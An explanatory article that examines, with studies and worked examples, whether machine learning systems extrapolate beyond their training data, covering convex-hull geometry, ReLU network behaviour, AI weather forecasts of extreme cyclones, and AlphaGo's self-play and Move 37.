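# Can AI systems extrapolate beyond their training data, or only interpolate within it? Evidence from games, protein folding and open-ended knowledge

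## What interpolation and extrapolation mean, and why the question is disputed

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value that lies between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating a value that lies beyond them. Someone who has measured the depth of a lake at ten and twenty metres from the shore interpolates the depth at fifteen metres and extrapolates the depth at forty. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, trace a technical use of the words to the 1940s, when the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener used extrapolation to mean predicting the future of a random process from its past, and interpolation to mean estimating its value between two observations.

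AI programs that learn from examples have beaten the best human players of the board game Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and answered questions on almost any subject. People disagree about whether such programs can extrapolate, which means being right about things unlike their examples, or only interpolate, which means being right about things that resemble them. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and a good deal of it is about vocabulary. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes it as a proxy battle, in which people who really want to know whether a machine understands anything argue over whether it extrapolates, without a shared definition.

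### Models, training and tests

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose an estate agent wants to price houses in one town by floor area and has data from five sales: 60 square metres for £190,000, 80 for £230,000, 100 for £310,000, 120 for £350,000 and 140 for £420,000. The model can be a straight line, price = a × area + b, with parameters a and b. The five sales are the training data, the examples that determine the parameters. Training is the search for the values of a and b that minimise the loss, a chosen measure of error. If the loss is the average squared error, the best line has a = £2,900 per square metre and b = £10,000, and its predictions for the five sales are off by between £4,000 and £12,000.

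A small loss on the training data proves little, because a formula with enough parameters can fit any five points. A model should be judged on a held-out test, a set of examples that the modeller keeps out of training. The test answers must also be hidden from the modeller. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained one small model a thousand times, from different random starts, on a wavy, sloping curve between 20 and 40, and then tested it from 0 to 50. Every run fitted the training range well. Over the full range, the error varied from about 29 to 185, averaging about 67, so a researcher who could see the test answers and published only the best run would report less than half the average error.

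The model in that experiment was a neural network, which is a formula built from layers of simple calculations. Large ones have billions of parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its training data are books, web pages and computer code, and its loss is high wherever it gave a low probability to the word that came next. The models behind chatbots start out this way, and their developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers and on problems whose answers a program can check.

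### Four meanings of the same two words

The estate agent's five sales are enough to distinguish four things people mean when they say a model interpolates or extrapolates.

One sense of interpolation concerns only how a model fits its training data. Instead of the line, the agent could use a curve with five parameters that passes exactly through all five sales. Statisticians say that such a curve interpolates the data, and they call a training loss of zero the interpolation regime. For a house of 90 square metres, the two predictions are close: £274,000 from the curve and £271,000 from the line. For a house of 180 square metres, the line gives £532,000 and the curve £1.68 million. The five sales don't establish which is right, so the prediction depends on whether the agent chooses a straight line or a curve. This is a simple case of inductive bias, the preferences built into a model or its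 training that determine how it fills in cases the data leave open.

Statisticians long distrusted perfect fits, since a curve that passes through every point also fits the noise in the data. Freeborn describes 2017 experiments by Zhang and colleagues that undermined this view for neural networks. Their networks fit even randomly assigned labels without error, yet the same kind of network did well on new cases when trained on real labels. A perfect fit is therefore poor evidence that a network has only memorised its examples.

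Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation geometrically. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside or on the edge of the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between them. Anything outside is extrapolation. If houses are described only by floor area, the hull is the range from 60 to 140 square metres. Adding the number of rooms makes the hull a two-dimensional shape. If the small houses in the data have few rooms and the large ones many, a loft of 130 square metres with two rooms lies outside that shape, even though the data include houses of about that size and other houses with two rooms. Each further measurement adds ways for a case to fall outside, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that with more than a hundred measurements a new case almost never falls inside.

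A distribution is, roughly, the process that produces examples, together with how often it produces each kind. *Into the danger zone* (2026) defines out-of-distribution performance as how well a model does on examples from a distribution other than the one behind its training data. A house of 90 square metres in a city where everything costs twice as much is out-of-distribution for the agent's line, which will badly underestimate its price even though 90 is between 60 and 140. For language models, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives as examples a change of language, highly specialised jargon, and an insult that becomes slang for something good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also includes changes in the user's goals, the form of the interaction, and how answers are scored.

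The last meaning, producing a new result, depends only on the output, which must be correct or successful and appear nowhere in the training data. Taken literally, this is easy to satisfy. No sale in the agent's records was for £271,000, so if the 90-square-metre house sells for that sum, the line has produced a new result. The results that interest people, such as the first proof of a theorem, are new to a greater degree, but there is no agreed way to measure how new a result is.

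The same prediction can count as both interpolation and extrapolation, depending on the definition. Suppose a house of 150 square metres on the next street sold in the same month as the other five. It is larger than all of them, so the prediction is geometric extrapolation. But it comes from the same market, so it is not out-of-distribution. Its size is not unusual either, because when one process produces every sale, a sixth house has a one in three chance of being either larger than all the previous five or smaller than all of them. If the agent had used the five-parameter curve, a statistician would also say that the model making this prediction interpolates its data.

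Technical writing often conflates the different meanings of extrapolation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) contrasts interpolation, defined as prediction where training examples are dense, with a group of situations that includes both values beyond the observed range and a changed distribution. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) keeps the meanings separate. It places a task beyond what a language model can reliably do if the task meets any one of three conditions: it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, it depends on causal relations that the training text does not encode, or it concerns a time after training when events have broken with the past. The hull condition is hard to accept as it stands. Balestriero and colleagues found that nearly all new images fall outside the hull, and if text behaves the same way, the condition would exclude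 almost every task, including those that models perform well every day.

In the wider debate, people usually use "interpolation" more loosely than in these definitions, to mean that a model answers a new case by blending what it learned from similar training examples. This is a claim about how the model arrives at its answer, which is harder to establish than where a point lies relative to the training data.

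### Hassabis's three levels of creativity

The best-known ranking of these abilities comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go program AlphaGo. He presented it at an MIT panel discussion, which the university's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023) recorded and transcribed. The lowest level is interpolation, which means averaging what a system has seen into a new typical example, such as a new cat made from all its pictures of cats. The next is extrapolation, which for Hassabis includes new pieces of music, analogies that people had missed, and new Go strategies such as Move 37, AlphaGo's famous surprise move of 2016. The highest is invention, which would mean coming up with Go itself, or chess, or cubism. Hassabis thought the systems of 2023 had the lower two levels but not invention, though he did not consider invention magical and expected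 machines to achieve it.

Hassabis has kept to this ranking. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's victory, Hassabis (2026) again contrasts a new strategy with the invention of a game as deep and elegant as Go. A few months later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that Hassabis described true creativity as formulating a new concept that does more than extrapolate from what humans know.

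"Extrapolation" here means producing a new result that is good by a standard somebody has already fixed, which has little to do with convex hulls or distributions. The rules of Go define winning, so a strange move can be judged by whether it helps win. No rule defines a game worth playing for two thousand years, so anyone trying to invent one has to supply the standard as well. On the same panel, Hassabis also remarked that AlphaGo, though better than the world champion, does "weird things" once someone gets it out of distribution. The program therefore extrapolates on his own scale but extrapolates badly in the distributional sense.

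Others grade systems by the tasks they can handle instead of by what they produce. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes a three-level scale from the AI researcher François Chollet. Local generalisation copes with foreseeable variation within one task, broad generalisation with unforeseen situations across related tasks, and extreme generalisation with entirely new tasks across wide domains. A system could do well on one of these scales and poorly on the other, since it could invent a good game without handling a wide range of tasks, or learn a dozen unfamiliar office jobs without inventing anything.

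### The main positions, and what would count as evidence

One view is that models only interpolate. Skycak's blog post *Models Are Just Data Interpolators* compares asking a model to extrapolate to asking a pig to fly, and Budd and Scarfe quote a recent textbook that makes a similar claim about neural networks. A more optimistic view is that interpolation is enough, given enough data. Kutz and colleagues find this view in an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which they read as advice to collect data until the problem becomes one of interpolation. They agree more with the reply of Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher and one of their co-authors, that problems start when extrapolation becomes necessary. Their example is the moon landing, which people could work out from the law of gravitation before they had data from any landing.

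Both camps think that models blend what they have seen, and Skycak agrees with the hopeful camp that a gap in a model's abilities has to be fixed with better data rather than a cleverer model. They disagree about whether data can ever cover enough of what matters. The blunt view can be tested on cases with no similar training example. Repeated success on such cases would refute it, and failures that persist as models grow would support it. The hopeful view depends more on how much data each gain in ability requires, which has to be measured. Its supporters also need to account for subjects where data are scarce or, as with the future, do not exist yet.

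Another position is that a system can go beyond its training data by combining a model with search and a checker. Search means generating and comparing many candidate moves, proofs or programs. A checker is a procedure that reliably determines whether a candidate is right or how good it is, such as the rules of a game or a program that verifies proofs. Hassabis points to AlphaGo and to two later DeepMind systems, AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which found a new way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Someone who holds this position can grant that the network itself only interpolates, since the checker can pick out the rare candidate that is both unfamiliar and right. The most useful evidence would be verified results that no one had before, along with tests of the same network with search switched off.

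Hassabis also thinks current models lack the step that produces new theories. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he distinguishes solving a hard problem from posing a conjecture as fruitful as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers, and says AI systems cannot yet do the latter. More solved problems would not count against this view, but a widely admired conjecture or theory from a machine would. So would the rediscovery of a great theory by a date-limited model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date.

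This evidence is hard to get for language models, because few people know what is in the training data. At the 2023 panel, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he had asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb. It answered that both involve a chain reaction, and Hinton took this as a kind of creativity most people lack. Shortly before, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had asked whether a chatbot that solves a hard problem has reasoned or has seen something moderately similar in training. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is the extreme case of such similarity. Milder resemblance also misleads, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training text.

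Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on data they know fully. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain almost no spelling mistakes. The researchers could therefore be confident that stories with added typing errors were out-of-distribution. But this approach limits the scale of the experiment, and a model trained only on simple stories may handle unfamiliar input quite differently from one trained on much of the internet.

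## What a neural network does close to its training data and far from it

### Inside or outside the convex hull

The geometric meaning of interpolation and extrapolation is the easiest to check on real data. A new case lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs exactly when some weighted sum of its measurements is higher than the same sum for every training example. With thousands of measurements, a new case might exceed every training example on any of countless such sums.

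Balestriero and colleagues quantify this with a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi published in 1988. If fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points are scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull shrinks to zero as d grows. For d = 100 this is 2^50 divided by 100, or about 11 trillion points, and every two further dimensions roughly double the figure. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, are only 32 pixels wide and 32 high, but with three colour values per pixel they have 3,072 dimensions. For that many dimensions the formula gives a number about 460 digits long, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

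Balestriero and colleagues tested whether real images, which are not evenly scattered, need far fewer examples. They used CIFAR, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They kept only a central patch of each image, or a shrunken version, and varied how many pixel values it contained. As that number rose, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially, and it became negligible long before they reached the full image.

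Balestriero and colleagues also looked inside a trained network. Such a network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, one per layer, and classifies the image from the last list. In this network the last list had 512 numbers, and they picked a few at random. When they used 10 of the numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull, compared with 26% for 20 numbers and 1% for 30. Since networks of this kind classify images very well, they conclude that a position outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will be right.

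Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it was applied in the wrong space. Suppose two artificial neurons respond to position along a road, one most strongly near the start and the other near the end. On the road, a point halfway between two training points is inside their hull. But if you plot the two responses against each other, the road becomes a curve, and the same halfway point is outside the hull because it no longer lies on the straight line between the training points.

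To find the low-dimensional structure in a real network's responses, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and then reconstructs the original. The classifiers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, had 128 neurons in the last layer before the decision. Compressing those 128 responses to four or eight numbers kept enough information for the networks to classify as accurately as before, and in the compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. This is partly because the space has so few dimensions, since tens of thousands of examples in four dimensions will surround almost anything that the same process produces.

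His more useful result came from a bottleneck of 16 numbers, where about half the test images were inside the hull and half outside. Bonnasse-Gahot could then compare how well an image's position inside or outside the hull, and its distance from the nearest training example, predicted whether the network would classify it correctly. Distance was a much better predictor. Images outside the hull but close to a training example tended to be classified correctly, while images inside it but far from any example were more prone to error. The better networks also placed new images closer to the training images, as one would expect if they work by blending similar examples.

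Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull in the original pixels, but only moderately far. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 27% of the hull's diameter away from it. CIFAR-10 test images were also outside the hull when images were represented by the 64 numbers that a trained network computes just before its final classification. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that the network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33% when each test image was replaced with the nearest point on the hull. That point is by construction a weighted average of training images.

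This counts against the simplest version of the claim that networks blend their examples. The closest blend of training photographs to a new photograph is usually a murky picture that a person would struggle to recognise, and the network usually misclassifies it. So the network isn't averaging pixels when it classifies the original, but it could still be blending features that it computes from the pixels, as Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest.

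The hull test shows that image classifiers routinely succeed at geometric extrapolation from their raw inputs. It can't show how they do it, because the result depends on the space in which the hull is drawn. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training data from extrapolation beyond that scope, where a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat. Both kinds of input are outside the hull, so the test is also a poor way to predict errors. It is most informative when there are few measurements and each has a plain meaning. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of a model that recommends clinical procedures for a patient older than anyone in its training data.

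### Straight lines beyond the data

A network's behaviour far from its training data is easier to study when researchers choose the true rule themselves, because they then know the right answer everywhere. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, using networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, a very common component. A ReLU multiplies its input by one number and adds another. It outputs the result if this is positive, and zero otherwise. Plotted against a single input, the output is flat on one side of a bend and slopes on the other. A simple network adds up many of these outputs, so its graph is a chain of straight segments. With enough segments, the graph can follow a smooth curve as closely as one likes.

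Any such graph has a last bend, after which it is straight. Xu and colleagues found that the straight part begins almost as soon as the training data end. Just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their networks' predictions. They also proved a version of this for an idealised network with two layers, infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. Along any direction away from the origin, the slope of its output approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

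Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly from examples with x between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network's graph continues from there at the same slope, its output at x = 3 is 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5, while the true value is 9. At x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. A real network won't match the slope at the edge exactly, so its outputs will differ somewhat from these, but x² eventually rises far above any straight line. A held-out test with x between −1 and 1 would not reveal the problem, because the network is right in that range.

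In the experiments, ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root rules. They did well on straight-line rules, provided the training data covered every direction. Errors were much larger when one input was held constant or some inputs were always negative. A constant input would be a problem for any method. If every house in the estate agent's records had two bathrooms, no method could learn from the records what a third is worth. Inputs that are always negative are a problem only for flexible models. A single straight line fitted to negative values of x also determines the predictions for positive values, but a ReLU network has different hinges active on each side of zero, so examples on one side need not fix the slope on the other.

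### Building part of the rule into the model

Networks can also extrapolate along curves if their activation functions have the right shape. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function correctly. A four-layer network of the same units did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers of x, which diverge from the true curve outside the training data.

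A more practical case is finding the shortest route through a road network. A standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, works in rounds. In each round, for every town, it adds each neighbour's current shortest distance from the start to the length of the road between them, then keeps the smallest total. Of these two steps, only the addition is linear. Graph neural networks, which pass numbers between connected points, have a similar structure, and their designers can choose how each point combines the numbers it receives from its neighbours.

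If the design takes the minimum, the trainable part of the network only has to learn addition, which ReLU networks extrapolate well. The more usual design takes a sum, so the trainable part has to approximate the minimum with hinges that fit only the training range. Xu and colleagues found that the choice made little difference on graphs like those in training, but the version with the minimum did much better on graphs with unfamiliar structures and road lengths.

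Changing the input can have the same effect. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network that receives only masses, positions and velocities has to learn how the pull weakens with distance, and it did poorly at unfamiliar masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then gave the network an additional input for each pair of bodies: the mass multiplied by the difference in position and divided by the cube of the distance. This added no new information, but it left the network only adding and scaling to learn, and predictions outside the training range improved. However, the researchers had to know Newton's law to do this, and they acknowledge that a suitable design generally takes either expert knowledge or a long search through possible models.

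More examples from the training range would not have determined which rule holds outside it. A rule that equals x² between −1 and 1 and 2|x| − 1 everywhere else agrees with y = x² on every example from that range, so even infinitely many examples could not distinguish the two. At x = 3, y = x² gives 9 and the other rule gives 5. Picking 9 requires an assumption that did not come from the data, perhaps that a single short formula holds everywhere. Choosing ReLUs amounts to making a different assumption.

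This is why successful extrapolation always depends on inductive bias. The fit to the training data won't show whether that bias is right. People are in the same position. The moon landing, which Kutz and colleagues offer as a triumph of extrapolation, relied on the assumption that gravity follows the same law on the way to the moon as on the ground.

Data from elsewhere can still help, either by covering the region in question, which turns the problem into interpolation, or by letting a network learn a useful transformation that a human would otherwise have to supply. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a network first learns from large and varied unlabelled data, may help in the second way. Researchers have to test whether it does so in a given field.

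### A weather model without strong cyclones

Weather is a good field for such an experiment because the same physical laws govern weak and strong storms. A network that learned those laws from weak cyclones should be able to forecast a strong one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), using NVIDIA's neural network FourCastNet. The network takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a forecast for several days. FourCastNet's training data cover 1979 to 2015 and come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

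Meteorologists grade tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model on data from which they had deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They trained a second version on the full data. For a third, they deleted the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether having less data was itself harmful. Two more versions lacked strong cyclones from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

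In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. Its pressure in ERA5 fell to 960 hectopascals, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues in *SIAM News*. The models trained on data that included strong storms forecast this intensification about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5, which in ERA5 means a pressure below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, and none went below 980 hectopascals in five days.

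The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When the researchers started a forecast from a cyclone already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the reduced data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range it had been trained on. This is a worse failure than that of Xu and colleagues' networks, whose straight lines at least continue in the direction of the trend. The failure did not show up in other tests, where the models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on everyday global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones. The version trained with data removed at random did about as well as the full one, so the failure was not caused by having less data.

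The training data did include equally low pressures, because Sun and colleagues had kept storms from outside the tropics, which often reach the same values. Those storms didn't help the models, apparently because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds strengthen closely in step with falling pressure. Storms outside the tropics draw on temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds are much less closely tied to pressure. A case can therefore be out-of-distribution because of how its values combine, even if each value appears in the training data.

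The models generalised to some extent to an ocean where their training data had no strong cyclones. Models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that the region's Category 5 storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and models trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones did the same there. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of the model trained on all the data, although they were about as good for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. This ability to generalise surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly contain location and a model could easily have tied strong storms to particular places. But the models still needed training examples of equally strong storms of the same physical type from elsewhere.

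Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts matched the balance in cyclones between the pressure that pushes air inwards and the effects of rotation that push it outwards. The forecasts did not match it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the full version was hardly better than the one trained without strong storms. The full version's success with Category 5 cyclones therefore seems to come more from similar cyclones in its training data than from a physical rule that holds at every strength.

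The experiment covers only one type of extreme weather and one model, which the researchers chose partly because newer ones cost much more to train. They expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way, but they did not test any.

### What later tests add

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) supports the finding about transfer between regions. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the maximum in the training data for its region. Two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because their training data contained similar events in other parts of the world. The review calls this "translocation". An event that breaks a local record may therefore still be within the range of a model's global training data.

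Recent studies of record-breaking weather disagree, and some seem to contradict the cyclone result. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found AI models did worse than a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found the reverse for heat, in every region and at every forecast length they examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

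Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers score forecasts. A model that must give one forecast and minimise its average squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the worst of them. Probabilistic models produce many forecasts, so they can include the extreme outcomes. This is a fair objection to some comparisons between AI and physics models, but it doesn't explain the cyclone result, because the full version of FourCastNet had the same training objective as the reduced one and still forecast the strong storms.

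The newest models also predict some aspects of cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. The best of the three, FGN, predicted the storm's position more accurately for about 90% of the 41 cyclones scored from 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. The models' training data included strong cyclones, so the comparison shows how well they predict rare events, but not how well they would predict events stronger than any in that data.

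In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did remove the extremes from the training data, though for a different task. Their model, StormGen, generates possible continuations of a rainstorm over southeast Texas. They withheld the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017, then gave the model the opening of each and a general description of an extreme storm. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak rainfall.

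This is some evidence of success beyond the range of the training data, but it is weaker than a successful forecast would be. The researchers asked for an extreme storm, so the model did not have to predict that one was coming. The model also tends to make storms too long and too wet, which by itself would put some of them outside the training range. For Harvey, its median estimate of a day's rain over two Houston watersheds was 268 millimetres, compared with 168 in the reference data.

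Sun and colleagues report, in a statement carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), that adding as few as five simulated extreme events to the training data can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of such events. The model is then no longer forecasting something unlike its training data. But a physics-based model has to produce the simulations, so the knowledge of what an unprecedented storm looks like still comes from equations that people wrote.

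## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero found moves no human had taught them

A board game program can create its own training data by playing against itself, whereas nobody can create record-breaking cyclones to train a weather model. The program can play as many games as its computers have time for, and the rules determine who won each one. This method, called self-play, is central to AlphaGo and its successors.

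In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A program can't examine every possible game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes 250^150 possible sequences, or about 10^360. AlphaGo uses one neural network to focus the search on plausible moves and another to estimate who is ahead without playing every line to its end.

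### Learning from human games and from self-play

The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the moves of strong players in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not been trained on, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

A network trained this way predicts what a person would play, which may not be the best move. The researchers therefore made a copy of it and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per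 move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The value network takes a position and predicts the winner. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could match a position to its game and output that game's result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on other games. The researchers then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on only one position from each. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer relying on memorised games.

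### How the search chooses which moves to examine

AlphaGo combined the two networks through Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the current position and branches at each possible move. Each simulation follows the branches to a position at the edge of the tree, evaluates it, and uses the result to update the average evaluation of every move along the path. AlphaGo evaluated a position by averaging the value network's prediction with the outcome of one game that a much simpler and faster policy played from there to the end.

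At each branching point, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, n is the number of times simulations have tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

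Suppose c is 1.5, Q is an estimated chance of winning, and the search has made 800 visits. A familiar move has a P of 0.5, 700 visits and a Q of 0.52. The second part of the formula is 1.5 × 0.5 × 28.3 / 701, or 0.03, so the move scores about 0.55. A rare move has a P of 0.02, 10 visits and a Q of 0.58. Its second part is 1.5 × 0.02 × 28.3 / 11, or 0.08, so it scores about 0.66. The next simulation will therefore examine the rare move.

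If further simulations find a strong reply and the rare move's Q drops to 0.45 after 20 visits, its score falls to about 0.49 and the search goes back to the familiar move. If the rare move's Q stays at 0.58, it will receive most of the later visits. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so it can choose a move that the policy network rated as unlikely if the search evaluates that move well.

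A move's initial probability, P, still matters, because a move that no simulation has tried has no evaluations in its favour. If P is 0.0001, the second part of the move's score is only 0.004 after 800 visits and 0.15 after a million, so a short search may never examine it. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the search used the policy network trained on human games than when it used the stronger copy improved by self-play. They suggest that humans choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best move.

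This version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Hassabis recalls that its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that the professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google later estimated the probability of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations and that the move contradicts all conventional teaching.

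Move 37 was remarkable because it was both improbable and good. When a position has some 250 legal moves, most of them must be very improbable, usually because they are bad. People also find moves that are improbable and good. Google gives the same estimate of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only one he won.

AlphaGo chose Move 37 despite a tiny P, so Q must have been high. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) attributes the high Q to the value network, which had learned from self-play, because the fast policy that played the quick games had learned from human moves. This explanation is plausible but not certain. The rules decide who wins the quick games, so those games could also favour a move that no human would choose. The search may also have found good continuations that the value network would have missed by evaluating only the position right after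 the move. Bailey adds that a newly trained AlphaGo might not have played Move 37, since its self-play might never have explored such moves.

Whether Move 37 was extrapolation depends on the definition. The geometric definition doesn't distinguish it from a routine move, because every new position counts as extrapolation. A Go position can be written as a list of zeros and ones that records, for each point, whether it holds a black stone and whether it holds a white one. If we give a weight of +1 to every entry that is one in the new position and −1 to every entry that is zero, no other position has as high a weighted sum. The new position therefore lies outside the convex hull of all the others.

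Whether the move was out-of-distribution depends on which games count as training data. It was far from what humans usually play. But Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the value network of the version that faced Lee had learned from AlphaGo's own fast games, over several rounds of play and training. If Bailey is right, those games included positions similar enough to show that such a stone was valuable. In that case, the move was new compared with human play, which is what Hassabis means by extrapolation, but the value network may have evaluated it by interpolating between AlphaGo's own games.

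### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned from no human games, so it is easier to see what self-play contributes. It started with only the rules and played random moves at first. Silver and colleagues also merged the policy and value networks into a single network with two outputs and removed the quick games from the search.

For every move of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move received gave a new set of probabilities, usually much better than the network's own. The program chose its move from these and continued until the game was over. Training then adjusted the network in two ways. It brought the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual result. The loss for one position was

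(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the probability from the search and p is the network's probability, and the sum runs over all moves.

If the network gives a move a probability of 0.02 but the search spends 60% of its visits on it, training pushes the 0.02 up towards 0.6. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with this move near the top of its list and can look further ahead. This loop works only if the search adds something to the network's initial preference. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat that preference produce many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

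The training data also changed as the player improved, because the network learned only from the most recent 500,000 games. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as a human beginner does. After 70 hours, it played long games with several battles at once. Throughout training, the network mainly had to cope with positions slightly different from those in recent games, and those positions then became training data too, so it never had to go from weak play to strong play in one step. Sun and colleagues' weather model could not progress gradually from weak cyclones to strong ones in this way, because its training data were fixed.

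A program that always plays what it considers the best move would produce very similar games and learn little about the alternatives. AlphaGo Zero therefore chose each of its first 30 moves in a game at random, with probabilities proportional to how often its search had visited each option. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The noise sometimes led the search to try a move the network had rated very improbable, and the search could still reject that move if it was bad.

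After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used much the same method but had started from human games.

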